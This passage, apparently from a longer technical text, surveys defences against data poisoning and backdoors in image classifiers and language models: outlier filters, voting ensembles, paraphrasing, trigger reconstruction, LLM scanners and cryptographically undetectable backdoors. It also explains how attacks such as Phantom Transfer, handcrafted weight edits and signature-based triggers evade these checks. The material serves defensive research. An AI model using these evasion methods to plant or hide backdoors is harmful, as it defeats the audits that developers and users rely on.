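Later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so a developer would rather find poisoned examples before training the final model. Ordinary curation filters help little because they mostly check whether text is well formed. A filter for poison has to look for some difference between poisoned and clean examples, and an attacker who knows the difference can try to remove it.

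### Outliers in the model's features

One approach treats poisoned examples as outliers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for them with the help of a network trained on the suspect data. They take one class of pictures at a time and find the direction in which the network's features vary most. Each picture then gets a score:

$$\tau_i = \Big( \big(R(x_i) - \bar{R}\big) \cdot v \Big)^2$$

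Here $R(x_i)$ is the list of features for picture $x_i$, $\bar{R}$ is the class average, and $v$ is the direction of greatest variance. A picture scores high if it lies far from the average along that direction. Tran and colleagues remove the highest-scoring pictures and retrain from scratch on the rest.

Suppose the class "bird" contains 5,000 pictures of birds and 250 pictures of planes with a small mark, falsely labelled "bird". As in Gu and colleagues' experiments, the network learns to rely on the mark, so its later layers respond strongly to it. The marked planes then form a separate group in feature space, and much of the variation in the class lies along the line between that group and the birds. In the raw pixels, the normal variety of the pictures hides the mark, and Tran and colleagues' method failed when they applied it directly to the pictures.

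They also prove that the method works if the two groups are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The average features of the clean and poisoned examples are $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$. The poisoned share of the class, $\varepsilon$, must be less than half, and neither group's variance may exceed $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Under these conditions, there is a cut-off with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples within it.

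This is because mixing two groups with different averages adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2$ along the line between those averages. When the condition holds, the added variance is at least $3\sigma^2$, which is enough to pull the direction of greatest variance towards that line.

The smaller the share of poisoned examples, the larger the gap the proof requires between the clean and poisoned averages. If 5% of a class is poisoned, the gap must be about 11 standard deviations, and if 0.1% is poisoned, about 77. Pretraining text isn't divided into classes, so the relevant share is the poison's share of the whole collection. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, that share was 0.00016%, which would require a gap of more than 1,900 standard deviations. The method can sometimes succeed with a smaller gap than the proof requires, but it clearly suits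 attacks that poison a sizeable part of a class.

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 marked and mislabelled pictures to a class of 5,000. In the 16 runs they highlight, the backdoor worked on 74% to almost 100% of marked test pictures before filtering. The filter removed all the poison in nine of the runs. After retraining, the networks gave the attacker's answer less than one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data. The filter missed the most poison, 57 of 250 pictures, in the run where the backdoor had been least effective. In that run the network had probably learned to rely less on the mark, which made the marked pictures harder to distinguish from the others.

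The developer also has to guess the maximum number of poisoned pictures, because the method removes one and a half times that number from each class. With a guess of 250, it would remove 3,750 pictures from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. If only one class contained poison, at least 3,500 of those pictures would be clean.

A more serious weakness is that the method relies on false labels to make the network treat the mark as important. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on correctly labelled poison with no visible trigger. The test made detection easier by limiting the search to the poisoned class, which had 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The filter was set to flag 135 pictures, but it found none of the poisoned ones in most tests and almost half in the best one.

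### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can fully solve this problem. Outlier removal comes from robust statistics, where researchers usually know something about the clean data, such as that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a trigger is just another feature of the data, and a detector has no basis for separating it from natural features.

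In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels alone. The hats then worked as a trigger, because adding one to a picture of something else made the network more likely to answer "cat". A cat in a hat is unusual, but its label is correct, and a normal collection of photographs could easily include a few. To remove only the planted pictures, a filter would need evidence that somebody had put them there on purpose.

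An ordinary feature of the training data can do everything a backdoor trigger does, even though no attacker put it there. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and someone can make a network trained on the original pictures classify a picture of something else as a tennis ball by adding a small one to it. Deer antlers have a similar effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found that such natural backdoors are common. They downloaded 56 normally trained models and found at least one backdoor in every model, 315 in total. In a model that rates reviews as positive or negative, adding one ordinary word could flip the rating of 90% of the test samples. Other triggers were small patches of pixels, which are harder to describe as natural features than a tennis ball is.

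Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. They sort existing defences into four families, and show how an attack can get past each one:

| What the defence assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's features, as in spectral signatures | An attacker who knows about the defence can design poison that doesn't form a separate group |
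| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change to the picture | The trigger can be something larger that still looks natural, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Correctly labelled poison can help the model learn the class |
| Every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can alter | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

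Their own detector also depends on an assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

### Useful detectors are still possible

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a formal proof, but the examples are enough to rule out a detector that works on any data and against any trigger.

Detectors may still work against particular kinds of attack. A filter that catches only mislabelled pictures forces attackers to use correct labels, which experiments by Turner and colleagues showed takes more poisoned examples and more work.

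The argument also covers only what a detector can learn from the examples themselves. If a developer finds that all the cats in hats came from one account in the same week, that is good evidence of tampering, even though the pictures don't show it.

A developer doesn't always need to know whether a feature is there by accident. A network that mistakes a dog in a hat for a cat is wrong either way, and adding pictures of other animals in hats should help in both cases. The tennis ball is harder to deal with, because the network does need to recognise tennis balls.

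How well detectors perform depends a lot on the test. Most studies test one attack at a time, although several people could poison the same large dataset. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once. Of the six existing defences they tried, spectral signatures did best overall, but three of the seven attacks still succeeded almost every time, and the method failed on a dataset of traffic signs.

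Alex and colleagues then developed a detector with a less restrictive assumption. Some earlier methods assume that a network learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and others assume that it learns them more slowly. Alex and colleagues found that either can happen, depending on the attack, so they recorded the loss on each example throughout 30 passes over the data and compared it with the loss on 250 known clean examples. The detector removes the examples whose losses follow the most unusual paths, whether they fall faster or more slowly than normal.

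This reduced the average attack success rate to about 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on the traffic signs, compared with averages of 64% and 84% for the other defences. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly. But the detector always discarded 40% of the training data, although only about 8% to 10% was poisoned, so at least three quarters of what it discarded was clean. That may be acceptable for a dataset with plenty of similar pictures, but it would be a bigger problem where rare examples matter.

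### Limiting the damage by voting

A developer can also limit the effect of poison without finding it. In a method by Levine and Feizi (2021), which Khaddaj and colleagues discuss, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on the answer. The method guarantees that a prediction will stay the same if an attacker changes no more than a certain number of training examples.

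A changed example can affect only the model trained on its part. Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 600 vote "dog", 200 vote "cat" and 200 vote for various other answers. The attacker does best by turning votes for "dog" into votes for "cat", because each of these reduces the lead by two. Even if 199 changed examples each turn one model, "dog" still wins by 401 to 399. With 200 there is a tie. In general, if the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction is safe against $r$ changed examples when

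$$r < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

The guarantee holds for any trigger, including one that no detector could find, but it requires that changing an example can't move it to another part. If an example's contents determine where it goes, one change can affect two models, and the 600-to-200 vote would tolerate only about 100 changes. The guarantee is also weaker when the vote is closer. If the vote were 410 to 400, the attacker would need to change only five examples to force a tie.

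The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. If a developer split the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts, each model would train on 50 pictures, or about five per class.

The method works worst on rare kinds of examples. If a dataset has 40 pictures of an uncommon breed of dog, at least 960 of the 1,000 models will be trained without one, and they will easily outvote the rest. The method protects against 40 poisoned pictures in the same way, so it can't block the influence of the poison without also blocking that of the breed pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a model needs appear in only a few examples, so they say the method can guarantee safety against only a limited number of poisoned examples if the model is to stay competitive.

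The method would be even less practical for a large language model. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, even if they all gave the same answer. Each model would train on only about a five-hundredth of the text, and the developer would have to run all of them to answer each question.

### A preference that filters couldn't find

In most of these tests, the poisoned examples contain something a person could in principle spot, such as a mark, a hat or a strange word. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that language models can also learn from differences that people can't see. In what they call subliminal learning, a model trained on text written by another model picks up one of that model's traits, even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. In one case, a model came to prefer owls after training on strings of numbers written by a model that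 preferred owls. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, which suggested that it depended on both models starting from the same weights.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned this into a poisoning attack that also works across model families. Their poisoned data looks like an ordinary fine-tuning set for teaching a model to give shorter answers. A model trained on it does learn to do that, but it also learns to favour a target chosen by the attacker, even though the researchers had filtered out any answers that seemed to refer to the target.

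The researchers used four arbitrary targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. They asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "What is your favourite country?" and counted how often it named the target. Averaged over 32 training runs, models trained on poisoned data named it 51% of the time. Models trained on equivalent clean data averaged 0.25%.

Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 data-level defences, one of which was a control that removed examples at random. They gave some of the others far more information than a real developer would have. The following averages, calculated from their results for the four targets, are for GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model on which they tested all 11:

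| Defence | How often the model named the target |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Remove 10% of examples at random (control) | 60% |
| Remove examples with unusually frequent words, compared with a standard dataset | 63% |
| The same, compared with a clean version of the poisoned dataset | 61% |
| Have a language model identify suspicious themes and remove matching examples | 54% |
| Tell the language model the target and how the attack works | 50% |
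| Have a language model paraphrase every answer | 33% |
| Activation clustering, which looks for separate groups in the features | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% |
| SPECTRE, another method based on robust statistics | 58% |
| Isolation forest, a general outlier detector | 57% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the actual poison | 32% |

Small differences in the table don't mean much, because each result comes from a single training run and 50 questions. Only paraphrasing and the specially trained classifier cut the rate roughly in half. The classifier's results varied widely around its average. It eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three at between 34% and 56%. A real developer would already need samples of the poison to build this classifier.

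Draganov and colleagues also checked that their filters weren't too weak. Both the word-frequency filter and the language model caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset. When told what to look for, the language model also caught every example from two attacks that hide information in normal-looking answers. But even with a full description of Phantom Transfer, it flagged no more than 5.8% of the examples in any of the four datasets, although every example in them was poisoned.

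### Rewriting the training text

Paraphrasing changes every example, so it doesn't depend on recognising the poison. It also helps against more conventional attacks. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on data poisoned with five kinds of backdoor. The backdoors, which made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, worked 74.6% of the time on average. When another model paraphrased the data before training, the success rate fell to 41.0%. Showing the rewriting model similar examples from a trusted collection reduced it further, to 30.7%.

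Rewriting weakened these backdoors considerably but didn't remove them. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, rewriting with trusted examples increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing by 38.5%. On standard language benchmarks, models trained on text rewritten this way did as well on average as models trained on the original text, or slightly better.

Plain paraphrasing did much less against poison without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt made 2% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples harmful, and the models then complied with 57% to 76% of harmful test requests. Paraphrasing the data first didn't help the two Llama models at all, and two Qwen models still complied with 58% to 59%. Paraphrasing guided by trusted examples lowered the rates to between 26% and 35%, but the Llama models had complied with less than 3% before the poisoning.

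This matches what Graf and colleagues found with rewritten web pages, where odd trigger words mostly disappeared but the meaning usually survived.

Phantom Transfer doesn't fit this pattern very well. The answers have no visible connection in meaning to the target, and much of the effect remains after paraphrasing changes their wording. Draganov and colleagues suggest that language models learn during pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording and framing with a target, and that some of these patterns survive a paraphrase, but they haven't identified the patterns.

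Even so, rewriting had some effect on both kinds of poison. Across all four models that Draganov and colleagues tested, paraphrasing reduced the average rate from about 51% to 36%, or by about 30%. In Halloran and Bhatt's backdoor experiments, it reduced attack success by about 45%. These figures measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

Rewriting the training data also requires trusting the model that rewrites it. Subliminal learning happens when one model trains on text that another wrote, and here the rewriting model writes the whole training set. If it had a hidden preference, it might pass it on to the model trained on that text, although neither study tested this.

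### What Phantom Transfer requires

Most of Draganov and colleagues' datasets were 100% poisoned, far more than a stranger posting comments on the web could achieve. Mixing in clean examples weakened the attack, and its success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

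Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with rare triggers. The difference may depend on whether clean data can counteract the poison, as in the spam-filter example. Phantom Transfer's basic version has no trigger, so every clean answer may weaken its effect a little. A developer could add clean data to weaken it further, but Draganov and colleagues point out that this requires enough data that the developer already trusts.

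The attack is therefore most plausible for someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset, or the model that generates it.

An attacker also can't reliably plant any preference they choose. Draganov and colleagues tried 30 public figures as targets on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The rate at which the model named the target rose by more than 10 percentage points for five of the 30 in the smallest model, six in the middle one and ten in the largest. For several figures, the rate didn't change in any of the three models. The attack tended to work better for people the model already favoured, though this was less clear in the largest model.

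The study covers only supervised fine-tuning with short answers, and nearly all its tests plant a preference for some target. The researchers say the examples looked harmless to them, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

The researchers tested whether an audit could reveal the preference after training. Petri, an automated tool that has one language model question another, gave the poisoned models about the same scores as a clean one. Simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked much better. Another language model flagged a problem in 100% of these tests on models with a preference for Reagan, but also in 30% of those on the clean model. A third method, in which the auditor writes the start of a revealing sentence and the model completes it, gave mixed results.

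Audits were less able to detect a version of the attack that used a trigger. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned, and the model favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned a particular politician. This backdoor survived both paraphrasing and filtering by a language model that knew how the attack worked. Direct questions and sentence completion were much worse at revealing it than at revealing the constant preference, probably because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to mention it.

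## Finding a backdoor by inspecting the trained model

Someone who downloads a model often can't inspect its training data, but they can run the model as many times as they like and read its weights. Researchers have tried to use this access to work out a backdoor's trigger.

A buyer should also check the file for ordinary malware, which is a separate problem from backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide code in a model file to run when somebody loads it, and that malware scanners are the first defence against this. A backdoor is in the model's weights and contains no such code.

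### Reconstructing a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor in an image classifier as a shortcut. Making a clean classifier label every road sign a speed-limit sign would require altering a large part of each picture, but if the classifier has a backdoor for that class, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign pictures from every other class to that one. A class that needs an unusually small patch probably has a backdoor.

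For a class $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\Big(y_t,\; f\big((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta\big)\Big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean pictures, $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the loss. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ sets how much the pattern replaces the original picture at each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The first term is small when the classifier puts the patched pictures in class $y_t$. The second term penalises large patches, because $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values. During the search, Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ so that the patch sends more than 99% of the pictures to class $y_t$.

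The defender then has one patch size per class and needs a rule for what counts as unusually small. Wang and colleagues divide each size's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and flag small patches that score above 2. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 86, 90, 94 and 100 pixels (invented numbers). The median size is 82 and the median distance from it is 8, so each distance is divided by about 11.9. The 12-pixel patch scores 70/11.9, or about 5.9, while the 70-pixel patch scores about 1.0.

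The method was tested on six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method wrongly flagged classes the attacker hadn't targeted, 23 of 1,283 in one and one of 2,622 in the other. The reconstructed patches set off the backdoors at least 97.5% of the time, but they didn't always match the attacker's trigger. In one face-recognition model, the trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstruction covered about 311 in a different part of the picture.

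An imperfectly reconstructed patch can still help repair the model. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed patches to some correctly labelled pictures and briefly trained the models on them. Attack success fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. In the four models they had poisoned themselves, the same amount of training without the patches left attack success above 93%.

An attacker who knows about the method can evade it in several ways. On the traffic signs, the method stopped working when the trigger covered more than about 19% of the picture, because the patch for the backdoored class was then as large as the others. It also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors, because a small patch was no longer unusual. An attacker can also make a trigger that works only on pictures from one class, so the defender has to search every pair of classes. The basic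 search took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 faces. At that rate, searching every pair would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggested a faster procedure but hadn't fully evaluated it.

The method can also find a working trigger that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10 in which the reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane and made the network classify images as airplanes, although that class contained no poison. A small patch therefore shows that a class is easy to reach, but doesn't show whether poisoning is the reason.

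### Why text is harder to search

The search for a patch works because pixels can change gradually. The defender can make a pixel slightly brighter, see whether that helps, and continue in the same direction. Words have no in-between values, and there are too many combinations to try them all. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, which gives more than 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

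A classifier also has a fixed list of answers to check, whereas a language model can write anything, so the defender doesn't know which behaviour to look for. Searching for the trigger and the behaviour together also works poorly because, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the quantity being minimised fluctuates too much for the search to converge.

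Ordinary words also cause false alarms. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review makes a model more likely to rate it as positive, but *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that the model isn't really wrong to respond that way. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that a search for triggers will rank many such words highly unless the defender excludes them first.

Finally, the trigger may be something other than a phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks triggered by a writing style or a sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites others in which the attacker spreads pieces of the trigger across a conversation, or in which fine-tuning the model sets off the backdoor.

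The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. The main alternative was to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was faster, but it worked best on small models when the defender had other models for comparison, and much less well on large ones. For large language models, the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That may be too pessimistic, because newer scanners don't search every possible trigger phrase.

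### Scanning language models

One such scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. Training a model to write a fixed sentence when triggered also makes each word of that sentence a very strong cue for the next, so a defender who adds the sentence's first token to an ordinary prompt may get the rest without the trigger. BAIT tries possible first tokens across many prompts and looks for one that always leads to the same text. On models that write code, BAIT both misses backdoors and raises false alarms, because code is highly structured and some continuations are predictable even without a backdoor.

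*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different side effect: models tend to memorise poisoned training data. Its scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a message, and a poisoned model often reproduces one of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and collects the strings that recur.

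The scanner then tests pieces of those strings for three signs of a trigger. When a trigger comes before an ordinary prompt, the model makes little use of the trigger's tokens when processing the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from its normal answer. The scanner puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

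Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 (88%). The other six inserted security flaws into code, and the scanner caught five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

They also compared their scanner with BAIT and with *ICLScan* (2025), which needs only a model's outputs. That method puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, because models that already have a backdoor seem to pick up another more easily. These are the shares of backdoored models that each method caught, all with the hostile sentence:

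| Model | Number tested | BAIT | Dummy backdoor | Memorised poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | Didn't finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The third method's developers ran the comparison, and BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models, so small differences shouldn't count for much. The dummy-backdoor method detected these models only when the researchers specified exactly what the backdoor did.

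The researchers didn't give the memorisation scanner the trigger or the sentence in advance, but they did adapt it to each of the two tasks. To decide whether a candidate trigger had changed a model's behaviour, they measured how similar the answers were to one another in the 41 models with a fixed sentence, and how many security flaws the code had in the other six. They also weighted the three signs differently for each task. A defender who didn't know what to expect would need a test for every behaviour they were worried about.

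The backdoors were also fairly easy to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues inserted each of their backdoors by fine-tuning a model on data in which half the examples were poisoned. A model is far more likely to memorise that poison than a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining. Many of the models also responded to incomplete triggers, so the scanner didn't need to find the whole phrase. In the smallest model, a single token out of five was enough about half the time. The researchers note that an attacker could train a model to ignore incomplete triggers.

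Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms on a hub with 100,000 clean models.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public 7-billion-parameter model with a hostile-sentence backdoor. The method's top-ranked phrases were related to the trigger, but none of them set the backdoor off. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovered a working trigger from the same model. An auditor could still use a list of related phrases to decide where to look, though the list wouldn't prove that the model had a backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning until it can state its own trigger.

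Studies of backdoors planted in pretraining are further from a practical scanner. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, deliberately included harmless backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, still classified that state as English in the middle and later layers after the trigger had appeared. A defence that checked those layers for early signs of French would find none. *LLM Forensics* (2026) split the internal state of Gaperon models into a large number of features, few of which are active at once, and found some that respond to the trigger. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and without knowing it, they would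 have found those features much harder to pick out.

### A backdoor that no test can find

All these methods look for traces that particular backdoors leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves no trace a tester could find by querying the model. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm plans to sell applicants a way to get approved, and it knows the bank will test the classifier first.

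The firm can use a digital signature scheme, the kind of cryptography that lets websites prove their identity. The scheme has a secret key and a public key. Whoever holds the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody is believed to have an efficient way to forge one. In simplified form, the attack goes like this:

1. The firm trains an honest classifier $h$ on the bank's data.
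2. It generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one.
3. It adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats the main part of each application, $m$, as a message and the least significant digits, $s$, as a signature. These might be the last digits of the income and the loan amount.
4. To get an applicant approved, the firm signs the main part of the application and writes the signature into those digits.

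The bank receives the classifier

$$\tilde{h}(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An ordinary application will almost never contain a valid signature by accident, so accuracy tests give the same results for $\tilde{h}$ as for $h$. The two classifiers can disagree only on an application with a valid signature, so any efficient test that found a disagreement would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. If forgery is infeasible, no efficient test can find a disagreement, even if the bank can query the honest classifier alongside the one it bought.

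Reconstructing a trigger wouldn't work either, because each application needs its own signature and there is no single patch to find. If the bank caught one dishonest applicant, it would know that something was wrong, but it couldn't use that application to construct another that worked.

### When the buyer can read the weights

This proof applies to a buyer who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A buyer who has the weights might notice that part of the network only checks signatures.

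Goldwasser and colleagues' second result for that buyer applies only to two kinds of simple model, random Fourier features and a type of network with a single hidden layer. In both, the trainer chooses a set of features at random and then learns how much weight to give each one. The dishonest trainer uses the correct data and follows the correct procedure, but draws the random numbers from a rigged source that hides a pattern in them. This pattern acts as the key to the backdoor. To detect it, the buyer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even if the buyer has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

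Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods, so their result doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model.

Experiments suggest that a dishonest supplier can hide backdoors from existing defences in more ordinary networks. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) wrote backdoors directly into the weights of image classifiers. They found neurons that the network could do without, made some of them respond strongly to a trigger, and connected these to the answer they wanted. Across four datasets and four types of network, the backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The attacker needed only a small sample of similar pictures, not the original training data.

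Hong and colleagues report that backdoors made by editing a model's weights can evade many defences, because those defences rely on side effects of poisoning that the attacker can avoid. They doubt that a complete defence is possible, since an attacker who knows how a defence works can adjust the weights to evade it.

These attacks all require control over the weights or the training procedure, which someone who only posts comments online doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoned data probably couldn't produce a backdoor that is undetectable, in their strict sense, to someone with the weights, because methods like spectral signatures suggest that poisoning leaves traces. Their theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that ordinary poisoning produces them. Phantom Transfer showed that ordinary poison can still be very hard to detect in practice.

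### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, running the classifier on many noisy copies and combining the answers. In the loan example, the noise would change the low digits and invalidate the signature. Rounding every amount to the nearest hundred would have a similar effect and would barely affect an honest applicant.

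This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. A firm that expected rounding could put the signature somewhere else or make a bigger change to the application. The buyer could add more noise, but enough noise makes the classifier useless.

Further training is less promising. The firm can build the signature backdoor so that it survives any later training by gradient descent, although Goldwasser and colleagues didn't establish whether the backdoors hidden in random numbers can survive it too. The trainer could also prove that it followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would have to show that it generated the random numbers honestly.

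For language models, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes removing unknown backdoors by using internal mechanisms they share with a dummy backdoor. But removal is hard to confirm when nobody knows the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* concludes that the methods its teams tried can reduce the threat, but that a defender can't be certain the model is clean afterwards.

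### How much a clean scan is worth

A scanner's detection rate applies only to backdoors like those in its tests. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, and scans it with a tool that catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.12}{0.05 \times 0.12 + 0.95} \approx 0.6\%$$

Suppose half of the buyer's 5% chance of a backdoor came from types the tool can't detect, such as those triggered by a writing style. The tool would catch only 44% of the backdoors the buyer was worried about, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan would be about 2.9%. If the buyer was worried only about a signature backdoor and could only query the model, the chance would stay at 5% no matter how many tests came back clean.

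A buyer should therefore ask which triggers and behaviours an audit could have found, and how the attackers in its tests planted their backdoors. The answers matter most when the buyer doesn't trust whoever trained the model, because the trainer could have chosen a backdoor that the audit was bound to miss. If the buyer trusts the trainer and worries only about strangers' data, the signature attack is no longer a concern. The audit then needs to have found backdoors planted through small amounts of poisoned data, which is a harder test than the one Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner has passed.

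## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data

When a user reports a bad answer from a model, a developer who still has the training data can use data attribution methods to try to estimate which training examples caused it. A good estimate would let the developer delete any poisoned examples, investigate who supplied them and retrain the model.

### Training again without an example

In principle, measuring an example's contribution is simple. Train the model on the whole dataset, train it again without the example, and compare the two models. In symbols,

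$$\text{contribution of } z \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{S \setminus z}(z_{\text{test}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L_{S}(z_{\text{test}})\big]$$

where $S$ is the dataset, $z$ is the training example, and $z_{\text{test}}$ is the input and answer that the developer wants to explain. $L_S$ is the loss on that answer after training on $S$, which is low when the model is likely to give it. If removing $z$ raises the loss, then $z$ made the answer more likely.

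The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many training runs. A different random seed alone can change a result a lot, as it did in the agent experiments described earlier, so someone who compared only two runs could easily mistake the seed's effect for the influence of the training data.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call retraining a model without a given example the gold standard, but say it is infeasible because every example needs its own training run. They used retraining for a small-scale check instead. They trained a small language model on 2 million tokens of literature, had it write sentences, and used several attribution methods to choose the 20, 50 or 100 training passages judged most influential for each sentence. They then retrained the model without those passages. The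 loss on the sentences rose more when they removed the passages chosen by their own method than when they removed those chosen by three other methods. The check covered only four sentences, and 100 passages were about 0.6% of the training set.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of retraining from the finished model alone. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to apply it to modern machine learning. Instead of removing an example, they ask what would happen if it had slightly more weight. Training normally finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $\bar{L}(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ examples. With a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$, it would find

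$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_\theta \; \big[\, \bar{L}(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) \,\big]$$

At a minimum, the gradient of this whole expression is zero. The extra weight adds a push of $\epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$, so the parameters move until the average loss pushes back equally hard. The strength of that resistance depends on how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The Hessian matrix $H$ records this curvature, and for a small move $\Delta\theta$ the resistance is $H\Delta\theta$. The two pushes must cancel out, so

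$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Every example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$. Multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated effect of removing $z$:

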